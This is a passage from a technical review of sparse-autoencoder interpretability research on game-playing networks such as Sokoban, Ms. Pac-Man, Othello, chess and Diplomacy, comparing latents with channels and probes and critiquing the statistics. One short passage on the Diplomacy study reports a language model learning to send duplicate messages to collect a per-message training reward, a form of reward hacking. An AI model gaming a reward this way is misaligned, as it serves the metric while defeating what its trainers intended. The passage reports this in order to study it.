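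| Concept | F1 of the channel | F1 of the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| Unsolved targets and boxes | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Solved targets | 93.0 | 91.6 |
| Next move is up | about 92 | 84.1 |
| Next move is down | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| Next move is left | 85.1 | 76.2 |
| Next move is right | 91.7 | 85.8 |

Two of the channel scores are calculated, "down" from the channel's precision of 98.4 and recall of 80.8, and "up" from the reported average gap of 5.9 points across the four moves. For the moves, the correct answer is the same on every square. For the targets, the channel and the latent both mark a square one row away from the real target, and the scores allow for this shift.

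Every interpretable latent the researchers identified had a corresponding channel. The latent did slightly better than the channel for targets and worse for everything else.

The gap is largest for "left", where the latent has a precision of 96.1 and a recall of 63.2, compared with 85.5 and 84.6 for the channel. Part of the difference could come from the choice of threshold, since a higher threshold on the channel would also tend to raise precision and lower recall. TopK could contribute too, because it sets a latent to zero on any square where eight others are larger, and no threshold can then recover it.

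The SAE may also have divided "left" among several latents that cover different situations. If so, counting a yes whenever any of them is active would restore recall, and the SAE would have lost less information than the table suggests.

The researchers also trained linear probes on all the channels together. The probes scored 91.9 for "down", 85.0 for "left" and 92.2 for "right", which is 3.2 points better than the single channel for "down" and almost the same for the other two. A probe can weight the channels in any combination, so it should have done much better than a single channel if the network encoded these moves along directions that combine many channels.

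With k at 8, the SAE can't copy 32 active channels, as the Heist SAEs may have done. It could still copy the strongest eight at each square, if they account for most of the variance. *Trained learned planners* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave) released the SAEs and the network, so anyone can inspect the decoder directions to see whether this happened. Copying would be less of a failure here than in Heist, because the Sokoban agent's features already seem to lie on single channels.

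### One channel with two signs

Channel 7 in the last layer (L3C7) represents two features with opposite signs. It is positive on unsolved targets and boxes and negative on targets that already have a box on them. The SAE seems to have separated these features, since it has a latent for each.

However, an SAE would make this split whatever the two signs meant, because its latents are never negative. These invented values show how two latents share the work:

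| Square | Channel 7 | Latent that raises it | Latent that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved target | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Empty floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved target | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

A single latent could cover all three rows if the decoder bias set the channel to −0.8. But the latent would then have to be active at 0.8 on every empty square, taking up one of the eight places there. An SAE trained on temperatures would likewise use separate latents for values above and below zero, even though temperature is a single quantity.

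The split makes the SAE easier to read because each latent has a single description, but it isn't evidence of superposition. The same two latents would appear whether the network stored two features with opposite signs, which Elhage and colleagues count as superposition, or one quantity that runs from solved to unsolved. Researchers can get the same benefit without an SAE by plotting the channel's positive and negative values separately, and the channel's scores in the table are slightly better in both cases.

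### Channels that hold a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the same trained network without using SAEs. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What they mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one particular way, such as right |
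| Agent movement | 10 | The same for the agent |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves of more than one kind |
| Next action at the agent | 4 | The next move, on the agent's own square |
| Next action everywhere | 4 | The next move, on all squares |
| Entity | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups contain the 59 path channels. If a "box right" channel is high on three squares in a row, the agent plans to push a box right across all three.

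Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover those 10 to 50 moves ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square at different times, one moving right and the other moving down. A long-term channel holds the later push until the first box has passed, and then the activation transfers to a short-term channel. The network therefore separates the two pushes by channel, whereas a magnitude code would use different activation levels in one channel.

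The four move channels in the table of scores are the ones that spread the next action over all squares. They come immediately before the layers that choose the move. Those layers need one clear signal per action, so it isn't surprising that a single channel represents each action. None of the seven concepts in the SAE comparison is a push planned many steps ahead, so the comparison leaves out most of what the path channels hold.

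### How the kernels extend a plan

A kernel is the 3-by-3 block of weights through which one channel affects another, or itself, at the next update. Each kernel can move information only one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that lengthen a plan from both ends.

Suppose that a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 6, so the agent has to push right from squares 1 to 5. The network first marks the box's square and the square next to the target. A forward kernel then copies each mark one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies each mark one square to the left:

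| Update | Squares marked in the "box right" channel |
|---|---|
| Start | 1, 5 |
| First | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Second | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

This is an idealised version of a process that involves several channels and layers. Negative contributions at the target and next to the box keep the marks from spreading too far. Other kernels extend a plan around corners by passing activation from, say, a "box down" channel to a "box right" channel. These kernels have smaller weights, so a plan continues straight where it can. If two short-term channels represent different pushes from the same square, they suppress each other and the stronger one stays active.

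Walls produce negative values in the path channels, and the same kernels carry these values back along a path that leads nowhere. This erases the path and lets another one grow. To test this explanation, the researchers looked for planned squares that were next to a square with a negative value and whose activation had just fallen by more than half. Making the negative value positive prevented the drop in 85.1 percent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 percent in short-term ones. Negative values also have other uses in the short-term channels, such as suppressing competing moves, which may explain the lower figure.

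The kernels also explain a failure on large levels. Activations fade as a plan gets longer, and the network learned weights that are only strong enough for 10-by-10 grids. On zig-zag levels, the network failed on every grid larger than 15 by 15. When the researchers multiplied the recurrent kernels by 1.2, it solved these levels up to 25 by 25. For levels larger than 10 by 10, they replaced the network's final layers, which accept only the original size, with a simple probe that reads the next move.

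The best argument for treating channels as the right units in this network is that the weights connect one channel to another, so a description in terms of channels also describes how the network computes its plan. The design encourages channels to act as units because the gates act on each channel separately, much as ReLU does in other networks. The two convolutions that first process the image have no such step between them, so their channels have no special status. To interpret these convolutions, Taufeeque and colleagues had to multiply their weights together with those of the following layer.

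### Erasing and editing the plan

To test whether the path channels matter for solving levels, the researchers erased what those channels carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute their values from the current image and the other channels. The share of medium-difficulty levels it solved fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent when the researchers did the same to the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered the share by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

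They then edited channels to make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to take, and compared the results with earlier edits along the directions that linear probes had found:

| What they edited | Success of the edit |
|---|---|
| Next action everywhere, channels | 99.7% |
| Next action at the agent, channels | 98.9% |
| Box movement, channels | 86.3% |
| Box movement, probe | 82.5% |
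| Agent movement, channels | 53.2% |
| Agent movement, probe | 20.7% |

The first two rows are close to the output, so their high scores are expected. The box channels are a better test of the plan, and they score only slightly higher than the probe. The agent channels beat the probe by much more, but their score is still low because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

These scores are also generous, because an edit counts as a success if it can redirect the agent to any alternative move. When the probe researchers counted each alternative separately, the box probe's success rate was 49.3 percent, partly because the agent resisted pushes that would have left a box stuck.

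Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' weaker results to how they were trained. A probe gives weight to any channel that helps predict the plan, including channels that merely correlate with it. An SAE latent trained only to reconstruct activations doesn't have this problem. But the scores for the Sokoban latents measure prediction, not the effects of editing them, so they don't show whether latents would control the agent better or worse than channels.

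### Four more networks

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on four DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random initial weights. They labelled the channels automatically using AUC, the probability that a channel's activation is higher on a randomly chosen square where a given event happens than on one where it doesn't. AUC requires no activation threshold. They gave a channel a label if its AUC exceeded 0.95.

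The method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each of the four networks, including both short-term and long-term ones. The kernels that extend plans also appeared in all four, and most showed the pattern in which competing moves suppress each other. On the original network, the automatic labels for box and agent channels matched the manual ones with an F1 of 73.7 percent, so the exact counts are uncertain.

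The broad structure is evidently not an accident of one training run, though we can't say the same about the roles of individual channels in Heist. But all five networks have the same design and play the same game. The SAE scores and the tests that erased or edited channels come only from the original network.

### What selection by eye could miss

Some channels in this network are harder to interpret than others. Of the 96 channels, 50 are in the combined and unlabelled groups. One channel in the second layer is positive for boxes that will move left and negative for boxes that will move right. The channel that spreads "left" over the board also marks the agent's square during the first of the three passes. The corresponding channel for "right" also carries information about future pushes.

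Taufeeque and colleagues also used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from the positions of objects and the future moves of the agent and boxes. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.66 for box channels and 0.48 for combined channels. Squaring these figures suggests that these positions and moves account for roughly 44 and 23 percent of the variation. The researchers regard the correlations as lower bounds, since a linear model of yes-or-no quantities can't capture plans that build up gradually or that the network later rejects.

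An SAE would add the most for these mixed channels, but selecting latents by eye is also least reliable there. A person will readily recognise targets and the next move in maps of latents, but a latent that represents a rejected path, or a push that depends on another box, could easily look like noise. The last layer's SAE had at least 512 latents, and the published comparison covers seven of them. The finding that every interpretable latent has a matching channel therefore applies only to latents that someone recognised.

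The researchers chose the SAE partly by how its latents looked, which could bias the comparison in the same way because it favours SAEs that reproduce familiar concepts. But they had many more latents than channels to choose from, and the latents still scored lower on six of the seven concepts. However, if they chose the latents by appearance rather than score, they may have missed higher-scoring ones.

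A fairer comparison would score every latent and every channel against the full record of the game, including pushes many steps ahead, and use AUC to avoid choosing a threshold. It could then test whether groups of latents explain the combined channels better than the existing labels do.

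## What have sparse autoencoders recovered from other game-playing networks?

The Sokoban study scored both latents and channels against the same record of the game. Most studies of other game-playing agents score only the latents, so they can show that an SAE found interpretable latents, but not that the layer's own neurons were harder to interpret.

### Readable latents in Ms. Pac-Man

DuPlessie's Ms. Pac-Man agents are deep Q-networks, which estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The agent chooses whichever of nine joystick positions has the highest estimate. The networks are small, with fewer than 880,000 parameters. Each SAE has 2,048 latents for a hidden layer of 512 neurons, and TopK keeps 50 latents active on each frame.

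DuPlessie judged latents by hand, looking at the frames that activate each one and at its effect on the action scores. A clear example is latent 55 in the earlier of his two studies, which is active on 1.05 percent of frames, when the player is moving left along the bottom of the screen. It raises the scores for going up or continuing left and lowers the scores for turning back, which is almost never useful.

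Latent 1410 is active only while the player is losing its last life. The game ignores the joystick at that point, so recognising the event doesn't help the network play. DuPlessie concludes that the network must represent the event in superposition. This doesn't follow, because a single neuron might mark the event, and he did not check for one. The death animation could also produce unusual activations that are of no use to the network, and the SAE would still have to reconstruct them.

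In the later study, latent 63 has two meanings. It is usually active when the player is heading for a power-up in the top-right corner, where it favours moving up and right. Less often, it favours moving right and slightly discourages moving up, which may help the player catch a ghost. DuPlessie considers this a failure of the SAE and finds it puzzling because most of the latents were unused, so one of them could have represented the second meaning.

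Latent 63 may distinguish the two situations by how strongly it activates, and an SAE has no reason to split such a code into separate latents. Plotting the latent's values separately for each situation would test this. Latent 63's effects on the action scores are harder to explain, because a latent in the last hidden layer has a fixed effect per unit of activation, so it shouldn't favour moving up in one situation and discourage it in the other. Removing latent 63 may have let another latent into the top 50, and that latent may have caused part of the change.

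### Does the number of live latents count the features?

For the later study, DuPlessie trained 24 deep Q-networks, then trained an SAE on each. The agents' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. In a test over 2,500 games, about 70 to 85 percent of the latents were dead.

The SAEs with the fewest and the most live latents tended to belong to weak agents, while those of the best agents fell in between. DuPlessie fitted a quadratic curve to the 24 points, and it explained 33.2 percent of the variation in score, or 26.8 percent after adjusting for the number of terms in the curve (F = 5.21, p = 0.0146). He suggests that the SAEs of the best agents may capture the "true" number of features needed for the game, and that the remaining latents die because they would add nothing useful.

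The statistical evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The F-test compares the curve with a flat line, so it doesn't show that a curve with a peak fits better than a sloping straight line. Each agent also has only one SAE. Two SAEs trained on the same agent from different random weights might have quite different numbers of live latents, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the variation comes from the agents.

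Even if the relationship is real, it could have other explanations. An agent that scores 358 points probably loses its lives early and encounters fewer situations, which would leave more latents unused regardless of what the network represents. The number of dead latents also depends on how far the average activation is from zero (see section 2), and that distance can differ between networks that represent the same number of features.

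The number of features in an agent shouldn't depend on the SAE's settings. DuPlessie could test whether the number of live latents does by training SAEs with 1,024 and 4,096 latents, and with several values of k, on the same agent. If about 450 latents stayed alive each time, that number would be evidence about the agent, but if it doubled when the width doubled, it would mostly reflect the SAE.

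Seventeen of the 24 SAEs had fewer live latents than their layer had neurons. If such an SAE reconstructs its layer well, as DuPlessie says they do, the layer may not be using superposition to store more features than it has neurons. The features could still lie along directions that mix neurons, but he did not score the neurons to find out.

Because so many latents are dead, the live ones are active more often. With 50 latents active per frame and about 500 alive, the average live latent is active on 10 percent of frames. This is roughly the threshold above which DuPlessie considers a latent unlikely to be interpretable, although many latents are well below it.

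### Concepts in a game with a hidden rule

In the Game of Hidden Rules, researchers know exactly what an agent should work out. The agent sees nine objects and has to put each into one of four buckets. A hidden rule assigns each shape to a bucket, and the only feedback is whether the game accepts or rejects each move. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* examines a version with two possible rules, and no shape goes in the same bucket under both. The agent can therefore work out which rule applies from one attempt.

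The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learned to make valid moves by imitation and then improved through reinforcement learning. Its weights are fixed during the test, so it has to infer the rule from the moves and responses so far. It usually tries one rule first and switches after a rejection.

The researchers trained an SAE on the 256 numbers that the agent computes at each part of a decision. As section 2 noted, part of the SAE's training was to predict the agent's action scores. They then scored the latents on eight concepts, the four shapes and the four buckets that the agent could choose. For each concept, they selected every latent with a precision of at least 80 percent and counted the group as active if any of its latents was active. These are the averages:

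| Concepts | Recall of the group | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Four buckets | 100% | 51.3% |

A group of latents can be less precise than any of its members. Suppose two latents are active on the same 80 decisions that involve a star, and each is also active on 20 that don't. Each has a precision of 80 percent. If their errors don't overlap, the group is active on 120 decisions and has a precision of only 67 percent.

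The perfect recall for buckets is therefore less impressive than it looks. If the agent chooses each bucket a quarter of the time, a group with these scores is active on about half of all decisions. The agent's choice of bucket is also part of the action that the SAE learned to predict, so latents related to it are to be expected. A large SAE also has an advantage on this measure because it offers more latents for each group, and this one has latents numbered above 8,700. The researchers acknowledge that combining latents this way can hide redundancy, and they did not score the 256 original numbers for comparison.

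None of the eight concepts is the rule itself, but some individual latents come closer. One is active when the agent starts a game by putting a circle into bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time because only one of the rules allows it. Another is active when the agent correctly puts a square into bucket 2, which only the other rule allows. Each is active for a particular combination of shape and bucket, so it could represent the move without a belief about the rule. A better test would compare each latent's activation on the same move before and after the agent has learned which rule applies.

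### Othello and chess from lists of moves

Some of the most detailed tests use transformers trained to predict the next move from a list of previous moves. They have no reward or goal in the game, so they aren't reinforcement learning agents. They never see the board, but linear probes can still recover its state from their hidden layers, as section 1 described for Othello. Researchers can then check whether an SAE finds the same board features without labels.

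Comparing SAE features with raw channels is less natural in these networks because the SAEs are usually trained on the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. No ReLU or gate acts on the individual numbers in this total, so there is less reason to expect features to line up with them than with the channels of the Heist and Sokoban agents.

In an early test from 2024, linear probes could accurately detect 180 board features in an Othello network, such as "this square is empty" or "this square holds an opponent's disc". An SAE with 1,024 latents had single latents that detected only 9 of these features with an AUC above 0.9, all of them for empty squares. Using separate encoder and decoder weights and an earlier layer raised the number to 33. In a follow-up on the same network, the number was 29 for an SAE with an L1 penalty, 1 for an SAE without any sparsity pressure,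 and 45 for an SAE with a modified TopK rule.

The sparsity pressure helped, but it may also explain some of the missing features. Discs in Othello often form lines, and one latent in the original SAE was active when five neighbouring squares in a line were all white. Suppose each of the five discs has its own direction, at right angles to the others, and a strength of 1. The L1 penalty is 5 with a latent for each disc but √5, or about 2.2, with a single latent for the whole line. If the line is common enough, this lower penalty favours combining the discs, even though the network represents them separately.

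Shared latents in Heist can't have quite the same cause, because two entities are never the next target at the same time. The Othello result is still a reason not to conclude from an SAE alone that a network lacks a separate direction for a feature.

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) is more favourable to SAEs. It reports that they separate the components of Othello positions more robustly than linear probes, which mainly find whatever helps with classification. The two results are compatible, because an SAE can find useful descriptions of a position while missing most of the features researchers listed in advance.

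### Two ways to score a set of latents

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on a chess network and more than 500 on an Othello network. Their list of chess features has 768 basic board features, one for each of the 12 piece types on each of the 64 squares, plus strategic features such as pins. They also proposed two scores that treat missing features differently.

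Coverage takes the best single latent for each feature and averages the F1 scores:

**coverage = average over features of the highest F1 that any latent achieves**

A latent counts as active if it exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum value. The researchers try ten fractions from 0 to 0.9 and keep the best.

Board reconstruction measures how well the latents together predict the board. For each board feature, the researchers first find every latent that indicates it with at least 95 percent precision in 1,000 games. On another 1,000 games, they predict that the feature is present whenever any of those latents is active, then compare the predicted board with the real one.

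Suppose an SAE has five latents for a knight on f3, each active in a different fifth of the positions with a knight there. Each has a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 20 percent, so the best F1 is only 33 percent. Coverage is low, but board reconstruction identifies the knight every time. A low count of single-latent detectors, like the one in the early Othello test, can therefore mean that an SAE has split features among latents rather than lost them.

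Both scores would miss much of a magnitude code. Suppose that one latent has the values 1, 2 and 3 for the blue, green and red keys, that the keys are equally common, and that the latent is zero otherwise. These are the best scores that a threshold can give:

| Key | Best threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Above 0 | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| Green | Above 1 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
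| Red | Above 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Board reconstruction would recover only the red key, although the latent's value identifies all three perfectly. The scores measure only whether a latent being active has a clear meaning, so they can miss information in its values.

Karvonen and colleagues found that many latents reflect surface properties of the text, such as whether a certain symbol appears. Others detect more interesting features with precision above 95 percent, such as a knight on f3 that belongs to the player about to move, or a rook's threat to a queen anywhere on the board. The threat would be difficult to find with a probe for each piece and square, because it is a relation between pieces. The researchers point out that their scores depend on which features they thought to include.

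### Rules for latents on a smaller board

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, looked for the meaning of every live latent automatically. The network plays random legal games on a 6-by-6 board, and 99.62 percent of the moves it ranks highest are legal. For each latent, Zhang trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict from about 700 facts about the game whether the latent was active. The third column of this table gives the reported shares, and the last gives shares calculated from the thesis's counts:

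| Layer | Latents analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 617 | 35.8% | 50% |
| 1 | 714 | 28.2% | 61% |
| 2 | 663 | 20.7% | 64% |
| 3 | 351 | 15.4% | 64% |
| 4 | 460 | 10.2% | 59% |
| 5 | 4,108 | 6.8% | 43% |

Zhang concludes that latents become harder to interpret in deeper layers. The trend is clear for nearly perfect rules but much less so at the lower threshold, where layer 4 does better than layer 0. In a separate comparison in the thesis, about 70 percent of the latents exceed 0.90, so the exact shares are uncertain. A rule with a high score can still be hard to understand, because a decision tree can apply up to ten tests in a row.

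Zhang also tested some latents by setting them to zero. This is a normal value for a latent, so the tests avoid the extreme activations that complicate the Heist results. One latent is active as long as nobody has played on square 16. Setting it to zero reduced the predicted probability of a move there by more than 90 percent at all 14 steps where the move was legal. Zhang also zeroed ten latents for an opponent's disc on square 20. The combined probability of moves that would be legal only without that disc rose from 20.0 to 34.1 percent. With an unrelated latent changed instead, the probability was 20.4 percent. All these tests come from a single game.

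Unusually, the SAEs in the thesis learn to preserve the network's predictions while using few latents, without any direct penalty for reconstruction error. With the SAEs in place, accuracy stays above 99 percent, which Zhang describes as nearly perfect reconstruction. But the later layers might make the same predictions from rather different activations, so the latents don't necessarily describe what the original layer contained.

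The comparison with raw neurons is indirect. Zhang cites earlier work that fitted decision trees to individual neurons in another Othello network and explained at most about 80 percent of the variance in their activations. The thesis attributes this limit to polysemantic neurons, since trees predict many latents with F1 scores above 0.99. However, variance explained measures how well a tree predicts the exact activation, while F1 measures only how well it predicts whether the unit is active. The networks and boards also differ. A fair comparison would fit the same trees to neurons and latents in one network and score both the same way.

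Zhang's thesis contains evidence that the number of live latents can be several times the number the network needs for its predictions. Zhang trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of part of a layer from its input, and removed their latents until accuracy began to fall. In layer 1, only 205 of the 820 live latents were necessary. Some latents were also near duplicates, including one in layer 2 with 29 copies. Zhang nonetheless regards a high share of dead latents as desirable, because it suggests that training has settled on a compact set. This resembles DuPlessie's idea of a true number of features, and the transcoder results are evidence against it.

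### Plans in a chess agent

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win, and a search algorithm uses these outputs to look ahead. Linear probes had already found concepts such as material advantage in such networks. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) looked for latents that describe plans, which a single position may not reveal.

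The SAE therefore compares two possible futures. Starting from one position, Poupart takes a later position from the best line of play and another from a worse line. The SAE reads the activations for the starting position together with those for one of the later positions. It has two sets of latents, one for what the futures share and one for how they differ. An additional loss separates them:

**contrast loss = sum of |c⁺ − c⁻| + sum of d⁺ × d⁻**

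Here c and d are the values of the shared and differing latents, and the signs indicate the two futures. The first part is zero if every shared latent has the same value in both futures. The second is zero if no differing latent is active in both. For example, a differing latent with the values 2 and 3 adds 6 to the loss, while one with 2 and 0 adds nothing.

To check the result, Poupart trained linear probes to tell from the latents whether a position came from the better line. The F1 score was 0.566 for the differing latents and 0.537 for the shared ones. If both kinds of position are equally common, random guessing would score 0.5. The differing latents do only slightly better than the shared ones, even though the SAE's training included a loss that rewarded them for this very task. (Poupart's text says that the shared latents did better, but the reported numbers show the opposite.)

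The method therefore did little to isolate what makes a plan good. Poupart also found that some shared latents acted like look-up tables for particular lines of play. He presents two readable latents, one related to piece safety and one to rook threats, and says he hand-picked them. Both could describe a single position without referring to a plan. He doesn't compare them with the network's channels, although this would be easy because each channel has one value per square of the board.

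### Object detectors without a sparse autoencoder

The CoinRun study described in section 3 found readable directions in a game-playing agent in 2020, before SAEs were common in this field. The study used non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like an SAE, approximates the activations at each position as a sum of directions. Unlike in an SAE, the directions can't contain negative numbers, and there are fewer of them than the layer has channels. The method can separate some features spread over several channels, but it can't recover more features than there are channels.

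The researchers applied it to the third of the agent's five convolutional layers. The 16 directions they labelled included detectors for coins, buzzsaws, steps and the ends of platforms. Some labels combined different features, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and "agent or enemy moving right". Other layers were much harder to interpret. This layer's results suggest that an SAE's extra latents may be unnecessary for a game with few kinds of objects, although nobody has compared the two methods on the CoinRun agent.

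### Tracking what changes in training

Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then move their armies. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SAE latents to find out how a language model's behaviour changed as it learned the game through reinforcement learning.

One study gave the written records of 1,800 games to Gemma 3, a language model from Google, and used an existing SAE with about 262,000 latents to label each word. It did not train an SAE on the hidden layers of the model that played the games. The latents describe what Gemma detects in the text, so they reveal changes in the player's behaviour but not how its network produced those changes.

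The records came from two training runs, one successful and one failed. For each latent, the researchers added up its activations over a game and calculated how strongly the totals correlated with the stage of training. Another language model then suggested meanings for the latents and grouped related ones. One group showed that the model, which played France, increasingly wrote in the style of Napoleon. Others showed that it sent more duplicate messages, probably because it had learned to collect the training reward of 0.2 points per message without saying anything new. It also wrote more duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward.

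This is close to what the Heist researchers recommend, since it tracks a simple total over time. A search for repeated text confirmed the duplicate messages. The search could have found them without an SAE, but only if someone had thought to run it.

The researchers tested whether the suggested changes helped a language model tell early passages from late ones. About 90 percent of the suggestions from grouped latents helped significantly, compared with 45 percent of those from single latents and 21 percent of those from written summaries of the games. The summaries were better at revealing strategies and faults in the game software. People benefited less than the language model. In a study with 25 participants, some of the SAE's suggestions and most of those from the summaries made the participants' answers worse.

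The researchers also added ten of the best suggestions to the instructions of a model not yet trained on the game. Its average score over 20 games rose by about 14 percent. This suggests that some of the additions helped, although 20 games is a small sample for a game that depends so much on negotiation and on chance in how alliances form.

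## How often do sparse autoencoders miss or invent features?

An SAE that reconstructs a layer well can still miss a feature or mix it with others. It can also produce a latent that has a clear meaning but reflects nothing the network learned. Researchers have measured these errors on the Othello and chess networks in section 7, but mostly on language models and on artificial data, where they choose the true features themselves. Some of the causes also apply to a policy with 32 channels, but the percentages don't transfer directly.

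### When an SAE recovers the true features

The proof by Cui and colleagues that an SAE can recover the true features exactly requires strong assumptions. The activations must be a weighted sum of independent features, all equally rare. The SAE must have no biases or L1 penalty, use the same weights in its encoder and decoder, and have at least as many latents as there are features. The directions of any two features must be at least 90 degrees apart. The probability that a given feature is absent must approach 100 percent.

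The result depends mostly on the last assumption, because features that rare almost always occur alone, and the SAE recovers a lone feature exactly, as with the key in section 1.

The assumption about angles limits how many features the proof for a ReLU SAE can cover. In a space with d dimensions, at most 2d directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, so the limit is 64 features in 32 channels. The seventeen obvious features of Heist would fit within this limit, but the four possible next targets are neither independent nor rare.

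The proof's solution is also unique only when the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. With enough extra latents, copying the channels gives zero error too. This undermines the researchers' further claim that the true directions remain optimal when features are more common. In the two-channel example from section 1, an SAE with four latents can copy both channels perfectly, while an SAE with the three true directions reconstructs a key and a door together, (0.87, 0.5), as only (0.43, 0.25). Without a sparsity penalty, the copy therefore has the lower loss.

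Cui and colleagues propose a remedy that gives each channel's error its own weight γⱼ:

**weighted loss = sum over channels of (γⱼ × (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ))²**

The weighted SAE gives smaller weights to channels that mix more features. Researchers don't know which channels these are, so they use variance as a guide, assuming that a channel with one meaning varies more. In tests with 200 artificial features in 20 channels, the weighted SAE recovered the features more accurately than an ordinary one when the features were fairly common. On the small language model Pythia-160M, it raised the average interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points. This score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a short description, so it isn't direct evidence that the latents match Pythia's features.

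Variance could be a poor guide in Heist. During a game, the channels that vary most change whenever the agent collects any entity, so a high-variance channel may have several meanings.

### Too few or too many active latents

An SAE can mix features if its L0 is wrong, even when the layer has plenty of room for them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five artificial features at right angles to each other in 20 dimensions. Each feature was present on 40 percent of inputs, for an average of two per input. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four.

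An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. The researchers then started another SAE from this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and it moved away from the solution. One feature often appeared with the other four, and the latents for those four each took on part of it. When the researchers made that feature tend to be absent when the others were present, the four latents took on a negative amount of it instead.

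A small example shows why training favours such mixtures. Suppose that a key lies along (1, 0) and a lock along (0, 1), and that an input is equally likely to contain the key, the lock or both. The SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. It can keep both on the true directions, or it can tilt the key's latent to (0.85, 0.53). These are the squared errors:

| Present | True directions | Tilted key latent |
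|---|---|---|
| Key | 0 | 0.28 |
| Lock | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The tilted latent no longer represents the key alone, but it cuts the average error by more than half.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect with 50 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 11 features per input. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the SAE's reconstruction error was 2.73. An SAE built from the true features but limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88, so choosing between the two by reconstruction error would mean discarding the correct one. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others were mixtures, probably because an SAE with more active latents than it needs can reconstruct an input from many different sets of directions.

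To find the right L0 when the true features are unknown, the researchers measure how strongly each decoder direction overlaps with the activations:

**projection of latent i = dᵢ · (x − c)**

Here c is the decoder bias. They calculate this projection for every latent on a batch of N inputs and sort the values from highest to lowest. The score is the value at rank n × N, where n is larger than any plausible L0. If each latent represents one feature, most latents are unrelated to a given input and have projections near zero, so the score is low. If the latents mix features, more of them overlap with the input and the score is higher. In the experiment with 50 features, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both n = 12 and n = 18.

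The researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the language model Gemma-2-2b. The score jumped when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs near this point also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, where each classifier could use only a few latents. The result was similar on Llama-3.2-1b. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the researchers believe most are too sparse.

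The two measures agree, which is good evidence against very low L0 values, but neither shows which features Gemma has. There may be no single correct L0. In one Gemma layer, the projections suggested that some latents were purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others were more mixed.

An SAE on a policy with 32 channels would need far fewer active latents than one on Gemma, but it could have the same problem. The features in these experiments were orthogonal, and there were more dimensions than features, so the errors don't depend on superposition. In Heist, the possible next targets exclude each other, so each latent of an SAE that is too sparse could contain negative amounts of the other targets' features. In Sokoban, TopK adds another difficulty because the same k could be too low for a square where several planned paths cross and too high for a wall.

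Researchers have a better way to choose L0 for game-playing agents than for language models, because they can train SAEs at several values and score each SAE against the record of the game. The projection score may be less useful for these agents. In 32 channels, 128 directions can't all be nearly at right angles to each other, so even correct latents would have sizeable projections on unrelated inputs.

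### Different random seeds, different latents

Training an SAE twice on the same data can produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They paired the latents one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted two latents as a match if both methods paired them, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

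Only 42 percent of the latents had a match. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30 percent did. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Many unmatched latents were still easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the network uses.

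The overlap rose with fewer latents, fewer active latents and longer training, and it was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had found an overlap of more than 90 percent. The Heist SAEs had an L1 penalty and only 128 latents, so they may be fairly stable, although their L0 is unknown.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report this kind of consistency routinely. They measure it with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which averages the similarity of the decoder directions under the best one-to-one pairing:

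**PW-MCC = average over pairs of |cosine similarity|**

Suppose that two SAEs have three latents each, with these similarities:

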